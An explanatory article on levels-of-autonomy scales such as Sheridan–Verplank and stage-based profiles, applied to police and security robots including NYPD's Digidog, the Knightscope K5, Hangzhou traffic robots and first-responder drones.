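# Levels-of-autonomy scales applied to police and security robots

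## The machines and the purpose of ranking their autonomy

An autonomy scale ranks machines by how much they do without a person. Engineers developed the best-known one, the Sheridan–Verplank scale, for undersea vehicles. Military planners and lawyers sort weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop, and the car industry grades automated driving with the SAE levels. Police forces, manufacturers and reporters now describe police and security robots in much the same terms, though none of the three schemes was designed for police work.

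Lawyers who study these machines mostly define a robot broadly, as a machine that takes in information, processes it and then acts on the world. Joh uses this definition in *Policing Police Robots* (2016), as do Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari in *Regulating Police Robots* (2023). It covers a drone that a pilot flies by hand, and even a stationary gun on a post if the gun has sensors and a computer.

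### Four kinds of machine

Tactical robots go into places too dangerous for officers, such as a house with a gunman inside or the scene of a chemical spill. Bomb squads have used wheeled and tracked models since the 1980s, and the newer ones walk on four legs. Boston Dynamics told Bloomberg that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police units for armed stand-offs) in the US and Canada now use Spot, its 75-pound four-legged robot (Kelly, *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*, 2025). Use of these robots has grown quickly, as CJTTEC, a testing centre with ties to the US Justice Department, could identify only a handful of American agencies with a four-legged robot when it wrote *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications*, some time after December 2023.

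Patrol robots travel around a set area to watch it. Police use them in streets, and private guards use them on campuses and in car parks. In Hangzhou, in eastern China, the traffic police put 15 of them at road junctions and around the West Lake on 1 May 2026, according to Global Times' *China's first robot traffic police squad begins operations, highlighting tech-driven management* (2026). The earlier version could watch only one direction at a junction, but the police have since upgraded the robots to turn and follow the traffic. LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026) reports that, by the police's own count, the squad had prevented more than 230,000 traffic offences by September. That is about 1,600 a day, and it is presumably a count of warnings, since offences that did not happen are hard to count.

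A robot's job, not its body, determines whether it is a patrol robot or a tactical one. According to Biometric Update's *UK police force to test robot dog equipped with AI analytics*, a Boston Dynamics robot dog patrols 11 acres by itself in 30-minute shifts at the Mercedes-Benz Stadium in Atlanta, which makes it a patrol robot. A robot dog from the same company used by a SWAT team is a tactical robot.

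The police use of drones that is spreading fastest in the US is the drone as first responder (DFR), which flies from a base to an emergency call before officers get there. By February 2026 more than 1,000 American public safety agencies, including fire departments, held the federal aviation waivers that such a programme needs, according to TechSpot's *First-responder drones are spreading rapidly across the US* (2026). The count comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and it measures permission to fly rather than running programmes. Lipton (2026), in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*, treats the waiver as a step that an agency completes before launching. Cincinnati's police began in July 2025 with nine docked drones covering about 40% of the city and had 25 covering roughly 90% by March 2026, according to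 Police1's *The hidden return on DFR* (2026), which reports on a conference session sponsored by the drone maker Skydio.

A sentry is a fixed, armed machine that watches an area. Sentries are meant more for armies and border forces than for city police, and the best-known example is the SGR-A1, a gun that Samsung built for South Korea's border with the North. They matter to policing as an extreme case because they combine automatic detection and a firearm in one machine, which makes it hard to avoid the question of who decides to fire.

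### Six tasks

An officer on foot walks, looks, recognises a face, speaks and decides what to do next, and because one person does all of this, the tasks don't need to be listed separately. With a robot, they may be divided among software, a pilot across town and an officer at the scene. Six tasks cover most of what the four kinds of machine do: moving, watching, recognising, speaking to people, choosing a response and using force.

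Even movement can be divided between the operator and the robot. A police operator steers Spot from a tablet that resembles a video-game controller, using live video from the robot's cameras. According to CJTTEC, Spot places its own feet, gets around some small obstacles and stands up again after a fall, but may need the operator's help with a larger obstacle such as a car. The Dubai police robot DPR2, a four-wheeled electric patrol vehicle shown at the World Police Summit in 2026, has no human driver.

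Watching means collecting pictures and sound, and recognising means working out what they show. People do both at a glance, so the two are easy to confuse. In Chula Vista, California, where police began flying drones to emergency calls in 2018, a caller reported a man waving a gun. The drone's operator recognised the gun as a cigarette lighter from the video and told the officers on their way. Nottinghamshire Police in England planned a trial of a robot dog whose camera software is meant to pick out handguns, knives, baseball bats and hammers, so the machine would do part of the recognising even though a person still steers it. Dubai's DPR2 goes further. Gulf News' *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* (2026) says its software looks for wanted faces and number plates, as well as street fights and thefts. The article was reported from the police's own exhibition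 stand and gives no error rates.

A machine can speak to people in at least three ways, which differ in where the words come from. The Nottinghamshire robot carries a loudspeaker through which an officer talks to a suspect. Drones in Fresno, California, play recorded messages, which police there find useful for clearing homeless people from private property, as Fenley reports in *Calif. PD unveils new DFR unit*. In Hangzhou, a tourist presses a button and asks for directions, and a language model composes the answer.

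Once a machine has recognised something, either a person or the machine must choose a response. When DPR2's software flags a suspected crime, it sends an alert to the operations room, and officers decide what to do. The Hangzhou robots make some choices themselves. When one detects an offence such as riding without a helmet, it gives a spoken warning, and if three reminders have no effect, it records the offence and sends the record to the traffic police. In *China's robot police patrol cities during Labor Day holiday* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua draws the line between robot and officer at "human judgment and intervention", though deciding to report someone already involves some judgement. Xinhua also credits the robots with both round-the-clock monitoring and eight or nine hours of continuous work a day, so its account needs some care. In Cincinnati, drone operators listen to emergency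 calls as they come in and choose which ones warrant a flight. The department says that 21% of the time an officer then did not need to go.

Police have rarely used force through a robot. The usual example is Dallas in July 2016, when officers attached a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a man who had shot dead five of their colleagues. Joh stresses that the robot could not make independent decisions. It would sit at the bottom of any scale of autonomy, yet police used it to kill, so a low rating does not mean that the stakes are low.

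### Automation, autonomy and the people involved

Automation means that a machine carries out a function a person otherwise would. Autonomy is the extent to which a machine pursues a goal without human intervention, and the word is clear only when the task is named. DPR2, for example, has a lot of autonomy in driving and none in arresting people. Teleoperation means that a person steers the machine's movements from a distance. The operator is whoever controls or supervises the machine, from nearby or from a control room. A payload is any equipment beyond what the robot needs to move, such as cameras, a gripping arm or a weapon. Payloads matter here because they add tasks without changing the underlying machine. An arm lets a Spot open doors, and number-plate software lets a drone recognise cars.

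*Uncrewed Aerial, Ground, and Maritime Systems* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), uses "autonomy" to mean the application of artificial intelligence to a vehicle's navigation and object identification. This definition usefully names the functions, but it depends on the technique used. The Hangzhou robots direct traffic with stored gestures timed to the traffic lights, which requires almost no artificial intelligence, yet no person intervenes. A definition based on human intervention counts this as autonomy in a narrow task, which seems better if the purpose is to find out what people still do.

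Claims about autonomy are unclear when they leave out the task, as in *The Unmanned Future(s)*, a report on unmanned systems published in December 2025 by the Innovation Lab of Europol, the EU police agency. *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* (Riehle, 2026) summarizes it as finding that unmanned systems act with growing autonomy, and that restricted autonomy is one of the main limits on the systems police now have. These findings can both be true, since the first describes a trend and the second describes current equipment. But neither specifies whether the autonomy is in flying a route, spotting a suspect or deciding to follow one.

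### What a scale is for

Engineers use a scale to divide the work between person and machine, and for police the practical question is how many machines one person can run. Joh's point about military robots also applies to police robots. If every robot needs its own operator, a department saves no staff time, even with a hundred robots. Newer drone docks launch the aircraft automatically and let one operator oversee several, and Fresno's pilots can fly more than one at a time after training. But the operator still has to watch a video feed from each drone, and at some point the work of recognizing what the feeds show limits how many drones one person can oversee. An engineer therefore needs to know which tasks the machine has taken over, which is much more useful than knowing how many.

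Prices give buyers reason to compare products. Spot starts at around $100,000, and the Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of its two with add-ons, while the Nottinghamshire robot costs £24,000. The word "autonomous" in a brochure doesn't help much with the choice. Industrial customers use Spot to inspect equipment and look for gas leaks by itself, but most of the police agencies that CJTTEC looked at steer theirs by hand throughout. A department can therefore pay for autonomy that its officers never use. An autonomy grade doesn't measure a robot's usefulness either. Knightscope, an American maker of patrol robots, credited its K5 with a 46% fall in crime reports in Huntington Park, California, but Isaacs and colleagues point out that the police chief there could name few arrests that the robot had led to.

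Lawmakers and the public look to a scale to learn who is responsible when a machine makes a mistake. In Dallas, responsibility was clear because officers built the device, drove it and set it off. It is less clear when software in Hangzhou reports a cyclist who did nothing wrong. Europol found that European rules mostly cover remotely piloted systems and leave "a void in terms of fully or even partially autonomous operations", in a passage quoted at length in Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats*. Europol expects the lack of guidance on fail-safes and human oversight to upset existing assumptions about accountability. A rule that begins to apply at "partial" autonomy needs a definition of where partial autonomy begins, which people hope a scale will provide.

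Europol's 48-page report imagines 2035, so it is better evidence of what worries the agency than of what machines do now. The roboticist Martim Brandão, whom Hart (2025) interviewed for *Europol imagines robot crime waves in 2035*, objects that it dwells on what criminals might do with robots and passes over what police might do with them. Autonomy scales can create a similar problem, because grading the machine can lead people to overlook whoever sent it or chose what it should look for.

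### One robot at several levels

Isaacs and colleagues set out a spectrum of autonomy taken from robotics research. It begins with teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot, as is usual with bomb-disposal robots. In assisted teleoperation the person still steers, but the robot may do some things by itself, such as avoid a collision. In supervisory control the operator sends the robot to a place, follows its progress and can override it or give it a new objective. The spectrum ends with what they call executive control, in which the operator states a general goal and the robot works out how to reach it. Some patrol robots can do their rounds this way without supervision.

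Scholars disagree about what autonomy is, how much it should matter to regulators, and whether it is the right concept at all. Even without that disagreement, police robots would be hard to rank, because one robot may perform different tasks at different points on the autonomy spectrum. An operator may steer it in a stand-off, supervise its navigation on a trip, and leave it to patrol unsupervised. If these tasks call for a low, a middling and a high grade, the highest overstates what the robot does in the stand-off, the lowest leaves out the unsupervised patrol, and the average fits only the supervised trip. It is therefore unclear whether a single level can describe such a robot.

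## The ten-level Sheridan–Verplank scale

A single level can't easily describe a whole police robot, but it may describe one of the robot's decisions. The Sheridan–Verplank scale, the oldest of the three schemes, was originally meant to describe single decisions. It comes from a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles to search, recover objects and handle things with a mechanical arm.

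Steering such a vehicle entirely by hand was tedious and invited mistakes. A fully autonomous vehicle would have avoided this, but Sheridan and Verplank thought that nobody yet had one or knew how to build one. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes the levels as a way to gain some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine.

In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan recalls that when the scale appeared, many people assumed a system was either automated or not. A 1951 guide by Paul Fitts had listed what people do better, such as noticing patterns and improvising, and what machines do better, such as responding quickly and applying force smoothly. If engineers assign each job to whichever does it better, people and machines never share a job. The scale's ten levels include intermediate degrees of automation,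 in which a person and a computer share the work.

The table gives the ten levels in the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) popularised in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The right-hand column applies each level to hypothetical software that helps a police force send drones to emergency calls.

| Level | Wording | Sending a drone to a call |
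|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer offers no assistance; the human must take all decisions and actions | An operator hears the call, picks a drone and launches it |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of decision/action alternatives | The software lists every drone that could go |
| 3 | The computer narrows the selection down to a few | The software lists the three best placed |
| 4 | The computer suggests one alternative | The software recommends one, and the operator launches it |
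| 5 | The computer executes that suggestion if the human approves | The software recommends one and launches it when the operator agrees |
| 6 | The computer allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution | The software launches the drone after 20 seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | The computer executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human | The software launches the drone and notifies the operator |
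| 8 | The computer informs the human only if asked | The software launches the drone, and the operator has to ask to find out |
| 9 | The computer informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to | The software launches the drone and mentions only the flights it rates as important |
| 10 | The computer decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human | The software launches the drone whatever the operator does |

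Levels 4 and 5 differ in who carries out the action. Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) puts the collision warning system on airliners at level 4. When the system predicts a collision, it tells the pilots, for example, to climb, and they should begin within five seconds. But it has no connection to the controls, and pilots may disregard it if they are sure it is wrong. A suggestion that pilots have five seconds to follow is close to an order, so a low level doesn't guarantee a person much time or freedom to choose.

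### The columns that later versions dropped

The ten lines above summarize the 1978 table, which took up three pages. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", meaning one decision, such as whether to launch a drone. Beside each level's description, two columns listed what the human does and what the computer does, with arrows between them showing which steps depend on others. According to Johnson and colleagues, the entries came from a short list of functions: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. At level 1, the human gets the options, selects one and starts it. At level 5, the computer selects an action, the human approves it, and the computer can start it only after the approval arrives.

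The short version lists only what the computer does and leaves out the person's work. Operators at level 6 no longer have to approve anything, but in the original wording the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", and Johnson and colleagues infer that the human has to follow what the computer is doing the whole time. They also note that the list of functions has no entry for stopping, so even the full table left out the operator's most important job at that level.

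The full table also showed who starts a task. Only the human can "request" options and only the computer can "tell", so the human starts the task and, by implication, then monitors it. This suits an undersea arm or a bomb-disposal robot, but patrol robots often act first. When a Hangzhou robot sees a cyclist without a helmet, it speaks without being asked, so the human's column would start out empty. A reader with only the short version can assign that robot a level without noticing that the robot, not the officer, started the exchange.

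Sheridan and Verplank expected computers to replace some of the operator's functions while "greater need and demand" fell on others. Police drones seem to fit this prediction, since a pilot who flies several at once steers less and watches more. The short version of the scale covers only the reduction in steering.

### If the human says nothing

The middle levels matter most to police because this is where the decision passes from the person to the machine. They are easy to confuse, but they differ in what happens if the human doesn't respond. At level 5 the computer acts only if the human approves, so without a response it does nothing. At level 6 the human has a limited time to object, and the computer acts if nobody does. At level 7 the computer acts without waiting for a response and reports afterwards.

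If the drone operator is busy with another flight when a call comes in, a level 5 drone stays in its dock, and the caller may wait longer for help. A level 6 drone takes off after 20 seconds, though nobody has decided to launch it. Operators may be silent because they agree, have lost the connection or have too many screens to watch, and the software may be unable to tell which. This matters more as each operator supervises more drones. With ten at once, launches wait in a queue at level 5 and go ahead unreviewed at level 6. Level 6 may still be better for launching a drone, since a needless flight uses some battery and perhaps intrudes on privacy, but it would be much harder to defend for a weapon.

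The question doesn't separate the other levels. At levels 1 to 4 the answer is always that nothing happens, and the levels differ in how much the computer helps with the choice. At levels 7 to 10 the computer always acts, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what it reports. The scale therefore measures help with options at the bottom, permission in the middle and reporting near the top. Johnson and colleagues similarly complain that the levels mix "apples and oranges", meaning work on the task itself and the teamwork around it.

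The same question applies to the Hangzhou robots' spoken warnings. If the traffic police say nothing, the robot still warns the cyclist, so the decision to warn is at level 7 or higher. The exact level depends on whether officers hear about the warnings that worked. If the robot reports only the cyclists who ignored three reminders, the arrangement looks most like level 9, because the robot's programming determines what the police learn.

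"Nothing happens" is a clear outcome for a drone in its dock, but a drone in the air without instructions has to hover, land or fly home, and someone has to choose which in advance. Walking robots have a similar problem, because even standing still requires active control.

### New York's tactical robots

*Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), a New York City Police Department policy updated in February, covers three tactical robots. Digidog is the department's name for its four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. PackBot, from Teledyne FLIR, is a 58-pound tracked robot with an arm that can lift up to 44 pounds. Avatar, from RoboteX, is a 25-pound tracked robot six inches high. The department gave these robots their own policy, separate from the camera policy that used to cover them, after the city amended its law on police surveillance technology in 2025.

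Under the heading "Autonomous Operation", the department states that trained staff operate the robots manually. An operator at the scene steers with a joystick or hand controller, usually attached to a tablet, and keeps continuous control. The operator directs each arm movement using live video. The department doesn't use facial recognition with these robots and doesn't arm them.

For most decisions, this puts all three robots at level 1. A person chooses which room the robot enters, where it points its cameras and whether it picks something up, and interprets the video. Without a command from the operator, the robot shouldn't move. PackBot and Avatar are also at or near level 1 for movement, because their tracks rest on the ground and turn at the operator's command.

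Digidog is different because it has legs. The operator pushes the joystick forward and chooses a way of moving, such as walking, crawling or climbing stairs, and the robot keeps its balance and places its own feet. It takes footsteps without instruction and doesn't report each one, so its decisions about footing are at level 8 or higher. At the same time, the operator chooses the route and directs the rest of the mission with no assistance, which is level 1.

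Johnson and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, how far a machine can manage without help, from self-directedness, how far it is free from outside control. Digidog is self-sufficient at walking but has almost no self-directedness. Inagaki would call this "partitioning", a kind of shared control in which person and computer handle different parts of one function at the same time. His example is a driver who steers while the car controls its speed. He contrasts sharing with trading, in which control passes back and forth. A level on the scale fits trading better, since one side or the other has the decision at any moment.

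The NYPD lists stairs, slippery surfaces, cords and a lost signal among the possible causes of a robot's fall, and warns that robots can injure people by falling over. It also makes the operator responsible for safety around the robot, so an officer could have to answer for a fall that began with the software's choice of footing. This is probably reasonable, since the officer chose to send the robot up the stairs and the department tells staff to keep clear of a moving robot. But someone investigating why Digidog fell would learn little from the statement that officers operate it manually.

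The score also applies to how the department uses the robot, not to the model. The NYPD bans its tactical robots from routine patrol, traffic enforcement and crowd control. A robot dog from the same manufacturer patrols the stadium in Atlanta by itself, so its choice of route scores much higher on the scale. The department could move Digidog up several levels by changing its policy, perhaps without buying a new robot.

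### Choosing the decision and comparing the levels

A robot's score can depend on which decision is being scored. Johnson and colleagues point out that virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. They give the example of the driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, which could be fully autonomous on the course but unable to go out for groceries. Similarly, a salesman talking about footsteps could truthfully put Digidog near the top of the scale, while a police spokesman talking about missions could truthfully put it at the bottom.

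One solution is to score each subtask separately. *Autonomy*, part of an online survey of research on people and robots, attributes this advice to Miller and Parasuraman, who add that a single overall score is an average. If Digidog scored 1 for its route and 9 for its footing, it would average 5, the level of a machine that makes a suggestion and waits for approval, even though Digidog does this for neither subtask.

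An average also assumes that the levels are equally far apart, but the scale gives only their order. At level 5 the human's silence counts as refusal, while at level 6 it counts as consent. The change from level 8 to level 9 is that the computer, rather than the human, decides whether the human is told what it has done. There is no reason to think these steps are the same size.

A single level can also cover very different arrangements. Miller, in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, describes a level as a label for a range of fairly similar relationships between people and machines. The range is wide at level 6 because the wording sets no length for the veto. A one-second veto is level 7 in practice, while a ten-minute veto gives the operator time to think, as level 5 does. Miller (2017) sees this as a problem with any scheme of levels, since each divides a continuous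 space with several dimensions into blocks. One alternative is to measure time directly with neglect tolerance, a measure in *Autonomy* of how long a person can leave a robot alone. Because it is measured in minutes, it allows comparisons of size. New York's operators keep continuous control, so their robots would score close to zero.

Even the order of the levels is open to doubt. Johnson and colleagues question whether a computer that only gathers options has less power than one that selects among them, if the person has no other way to know the options. Suppose that drone software at level 3 shows an operator three emergency calls out of forty and lets the operator choose. At level 5, the software might recommend one call while all forty stay on the screen. The level 3 operator chooses more freely, but only among the three calls the software picked, so the lower level may leave more of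 the decision to the machine.

A level also doesn't measure how good a machine's decisions are. A patrol robot that wrongly warns one cyclist in a hundred gets the same level as one that wrongly warns one in three. Inagaki notes that the airliner system sometimes gives unnecessary warnings, and this doesn't change its level. Jamieson and Skraaning drew on twenty years of realistic simulator studies, in which people ran complex industrial processes, and found that level-based models were of little use for predicting how well people and machines perform together. Police work may differ, but a buyer who assumes that level 5 is safer than level 6 is guessing until someone tests both.

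Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to placing the levels on one line, because the line implies that more automation always means less human control. He plots the two on separate axes. An airbag has high automation and low human control, since nobody could react in time, and riding a bicycle is the reverse. A surgical robot can be high on both, because it helps surgeons make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach. Digidog is similar, because software that places its feet gives the operator more control over where it goes. Nobody could steer four legs up a staircase joint by joint. The objection is strongest when a whole machine is given a single level. For one decision, more automation does mean less human control, because a drone can't both wait for approval and leave without it.

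### Description and prescription

Sheridan has replied to much of this criticism that people asked too much of the scale. In 2000 he wrote that readers had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected, as quoted by both Johnson and colleagues and Shneiderman. In 2018, Canellas and Haga (2020) report, he explained that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation", and he gave the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated cars as an example of levels that don't suit their context. According to Shneiderman, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the levels attractive but "unproductive" as the basis for a development plan, which is consistent with Sheridan's account.

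This is a fair answer to the complaint that the levels don't tell designers what to build, but a weaker one to the doubts about order and the choice of decision, because a description also needs to put things in the right order. It is also harder to accept given the 2000 paper, in which Parasuraman, Sheridan and colleagues offer a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and recommend levels for particular cases. That paper made the ten-line version popular, so readers had some excuse for taking the levels as design advice.

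In that paper, however, Parasuraman and colleagues base their advice on more than the levels. They apply the levels separately to four kinds of function, from acquiring information to carrying out an action. They then judge a design mainly by how it affects its users' performance, and after that by its reliability and how serious its consequences are. A police force that wrote a maximum level into its rules would need the same information. "Level 5 for launching drones" clearly means that a drone stays in its dock until someone approves the flight, but whether the rule is good depends on how often the software picks the right calls and how long people wait for help while the operator is busy.

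## Separate ratings for sensing, analysis, decision and action

A rule such as "level 5 for launching drones" covers only the choice to launch. The task also includes taking in the emergency call, working out what is happening and flying the drone, and people may do some of this work while software does the rest. Parasuraman and colleagues divide a task into sensing, analysis, decision and action, which together cover all of this work. They rate each stage separately, from fully manual to fully automatic, and the four ratings form a profile that replaces the single overall level.

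The table defines the stages and applies them to a search for a stolen car.

| Stage | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collecting and recording data, and sometimes sorting it | A camera on a patrol car photographs the number plates it passes |
| Analysing information | Working out what the data mean | Software reads each plate and compares it with a list of stolen cars |
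| Choosing an action | Picking a response | Software recommends following the car instead of stopping it |
| Carrying out the action | Doing what was chosen | A drone takes off and follows the car |

A plate reader may photograph and match plates by itself while an officer decides whether to stop the car. In another system, an officer may spot and report the car, and software then picks and launches a drone. Both systems automate two stages, but only the first leaves the decision about the driver to an officer.

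Identifying a car as stolen is analysis, and choosing to stop it is a decision. But if a department orders its officers to stop every car that the software flags, the software's analysis also determines which cars they stop, even though the department didn't buy it to make decisions. A profile, like a single score, therefore depends on a department's orders as well as its equipment.

The ten Sheridan–Verplank levels fit decision and action best, and *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of research on farm robots, uses them to score robots on those two stages. One level gives the human a limited time to veto, which is hard to apply to a camera that simply records. For acquiring and analysing information, the 2000 model defines the two ends of the range but little of the middle, so two careful people could rate the same plate reader differently.

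### Ten degrees of robot autonomy

Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, adapted this approach to robots. They divided a task into sensing, planning and acting, a division that robot programmers already used. Planning covers both analysis and decision, so they have three parts instead of the four that Parasuraman and colleagues have. For each part they asked whether the human, the robot or both do the work, and they ranked the combinations on a ten-level scale. The police examples in the table are illustrations that do not come from their paper.

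| Degree | Sensing | Planning | Acting | Police example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Human | Human | Human | An officer searches a building on foot |
| Teleoperation | Both | Human | Both | An officer steers a bomb-disposal robot and can prompt it to grip an object |
| Assisted teleoperation | Both | Human | Both | The officer steers, but the robot swerves to avoid a wall |
| Batch processing | Both | Human | Robot | An officer plots a route and a drone flies it |
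| Decision support | Both | Both | Robot | The robot proposes several routes and the officer picks one |
| Shared control with human initiative | Both | Both | Robot | The robot searches a building, and the officer steps in if it struggles |
| Shared control with robot initiative | Both | Both | Robot | The robot searches a building and asks for help at a blocked door |
| Executive control | Robot | Both | Robot | An officer names a destination and the robot works out how to get there |
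| Supervisory control | Both | Robot | Robot | The robot plans and makes its rounds while an operator watches and can override it |
| Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | The robot makes its rounds with nobody involved |

Some neighbouring degrees have identical entries because they differ in who takes the initiative. In ordinary teleoperation the officer asks the robot for help with a grip, which Isaacs and colleagues call "action support". In assisted teleoperation the robot intervenes without a request. Similarly, in shared control with human initiative the operator has to notice that the robot is in trouble, whereas with robot initiative the robot has to detect the problem and ask for help. An operator who runs several robots would probably prefer to wait for requests, but this works only if the robots can detect their own mistakes, such as searching the wrong flat.

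Executive and supervisory control are harder to rank. Beer and colleagues rank supervisory control higher, while Isaacs and colleagues end their spectrum with executive control. Both orders are reasonable, because supervisory control leaves more of the planning to the robot and executive control leaves it more of the sensing.

*Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* criticises the ten degrees as a one-dimensional scale of human involvement. This is slightly unfair, since the three columns hold more information than a one-dimensional scale would. But anyone who reports only the name of a degree loses that information, and the names aren't standard either. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, which describes household robots that people control with eye movements and brain signals, "assisted teleoperation" means that the user gives nearly every instruction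 and the robot carries them out. Beer and colleagues use the same term for a robot that intervenes unasked. A police buyer who reads it in a brochure would need to ask which meaning the seller intends.

### A profile of the Knightscope K5

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, use 2014 press reports to describe the K5, a 300-pound wheeled patrol robot with a top speed of 18 mph. Knightscope wanted it to roam shopping malls and company campuses, collect and analyse data, and alert the police to possible problems. Isaacs and colleagues base their account of unsupervised patrols partly on Knightscope's product pages. Neither account rests on an independent test, so a profile based on them describes the K5 as Knightscope advertised it.

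The task in this profile is dealing with trouble in a car park. Each stage gets a rating from 1 to 10, as on the Sheridan–Verplank scale.

| Stage | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 9 | It patrols and records without an operator, though people choose the area |
| Analysing information | 6 | Isaacs and colleagues list plate reading and the detection of set events, such as an open window or a person in a restricted area |
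| Choosing an action | 1 | Hartzog and colleagues describe a robot that alerts people, who then choose a response |
| Carrying out the action | 1 | A guard or officer has to go there, ask questions and make any arrest |

The rating for analysis is the least certain. People decide in advance which events count, and software that detects someone in a restricted area presumably can't tell a burglar from a cleaner. Someone in a control room has to work that out, so the robot does only part of the analysis. Readers might choose 8 if they think detection is most of the analysis, or 4 if they think interpretation is.

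The K5 sends the alert without human approval, so this step would score 7 or higher if it counted as a decision. The profile rates it as the last step of analysis, because an alert informs the guards but does not yet change what happens to the person in the car park. If the K5 ordered people to leave, as the Hangzhou robots tell cyclists to put on helmets, its decision rating would have to rise.

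The K5's four ratings average 4.25. Level 4 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale is a computer that suggests one course of action, which the K5 doesn't do at any stage. The average understates the robot's autonomy in watching and overstates its autonomy in decision-making. Reversing the ratings to 1, 1, 6 and 9 would give the same average, but that machine would rely on an officer to watch and to recognise trouble, and would then choose a response and carry it out unless someone objected in time. Most people would want much stricter rules for that machine than for the K5.

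Driving needs its own profile. The K5 senses obstacles, locates them, chooses a path and moves with little or no help, so it might score 9 at every stage. Adding these four ratings to the others would bring the average to 6.6, between a machine that acts unless a person vetoes it and one that acts and then reports. The K5 would then seem to act on its own authority simply because it avoids obstacles well. In 2023, as Isaacs and colleagues report, New York's police announced that a K5 would autonomously patrol Times Square and its subway station. "Autonomously" is accurate for the driving and most of the watching, but a commuter could easily think it includes the policing.

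A profile also helps to check sellers' claims. Sellers say the K5 can read 1,500 number plates a minute, but even at top speed between two rows of parked cars it would pass only about 400, so the figure must be the software's limit, not a rate a customer would see. They also quote a price of $6.25 an hour, which Hartzog and colleagues compare with the federal minimum wage of $7.25. A guard on that wage covers all four stages, while the K5 covers most of sensing and analysis, so its owner still has to pay someone to respond. The company's chief executive, William Li, also wrote of reducing crime by 50%. Hartzog and colleagues object that he wants to prevent crime but has built a more efficient way to detect it. The K5 watches and analyses, but preventing a crime requires someone to act or a robot whose presence deters people.

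### Surveillance, analysis and action

Lawyers and engineers have produced a version of the stages for law enforcement. Lisa Shay, an engineer at the US military academy at West Point, presented it in 2012 with four colleagues, including the law professor Woodrow Hartzog. Hartzog (2013) later summarised it in *Confronting Automated Law Enforcement* as a loop of surveillance, analysis and enforcement, any part of which a government might automate, with consequences it may not intend.

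Hartzog and colleagues define automated law enforcement as a computer system that uses unattended sensors to determine that someone has committed a crime or is about to, and then responds, for example by warning the person or informing the police. The Hangzhou traffic robots meet this definition, and the K5 probably does when it reports an intruder.

The legal stages differ from those of Parasuraman and colleagues, despite the similar names. Surveillance continues until a person or machine determines that a crime may have taken place, so it includes some of what engineers call analysis. Legal analysis means identifying the suspect and establishing guilt. It includes any trial and ends with a sentence. Action means carrying out the sentence, which may be anything from posting a ticket to imprisonment. The legal version therefore covers months and several institutions, while the engineers usually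 have in mind one operator and one machine. The legal version has no separate stage for decisions. It treats them as the end of analysis, much as Beer and colleagues include them in planning.

A red-light camera shows how far automation can go without a robot. The camera photographs cars that enter the junction after the light turns red, often with a grace period of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. Software reads the plate and looks up the owner, and a machine prints and posts the ticket. Hartzog and colleagues describe a version in which an official makes only a cursory check. That system would score about 9 at all four of the engineers' stages, higher than a robot that navigates Times Square on its own. This ranking is right if the question is who punishes people.

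The legal scholar Mary Anne Franks discussed the 2012 paper when Shay and her colleagues presented it. According to notes by Blackman (2012) in *Confronting Automated Law Enforcement*, Franks worried that automated enforcement is rigid and leaves no room for mercy. She also raised *Ceballos*, a 1974 California case about a spring-loaded gun, a trap that fires when a door opens. Such a trap is hard to rate for analysis, since neither the machine nor a person works out who opened the door. The rating scales assume that a person or machine carries out each stage, and a missing stage is more alarming than a high or low rating. The same gap would appear, with milder results, if a patrol robot sent its alerts to a control room where nobody read them.

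Hartzog and colleagues conclude that a government which automates one stage should deliberately keep some human inefficiency in another. Legislators wrote many laws assuming that the police would overlook some offences, and a system that catches every offender changes what those laws mean in practice. Inefficiency here mostly means people with free will, so a clerk who puts automatic tickets in envelopes wouldn't be enough. The K5 satisfies this principle because a person chooses the response. But the principle doesn't specify which stage needs a person, and experiments with automated systems suggest that the stage matters.

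### What happens when the automation fails

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments on this question, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They ranked one system as more automated than another if it had a higher level at the same stage, automated a later stage, or both. They could not rank two systems if one had the higher level at an early stage and the other had it at a late stage. This method therefore can't rank the K5 against the machine with the opposite ratings, which is another reason to distrust the average the two machines share.

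For each experiment, the researchers calculated a correlation between the degree of automation and the results. It is +1 if every step up in automation improved the results, −1 if every step made them worse, and 0 if there was no pattern. The average was +0.51 in 16 experiments that measured routine performance while the automation was working properly. It fell to −0.34 in nine experiments that measured performance after the automation broke down and people had to take over by hand, so more automation tended to make those results worse. Operators also tended to know less about what was going on as automation increased, with an average of −0.29 over 11 experiments. Because the researchers had only rank orders, these correlations measure how consistent the direction was, not how large the effect was.

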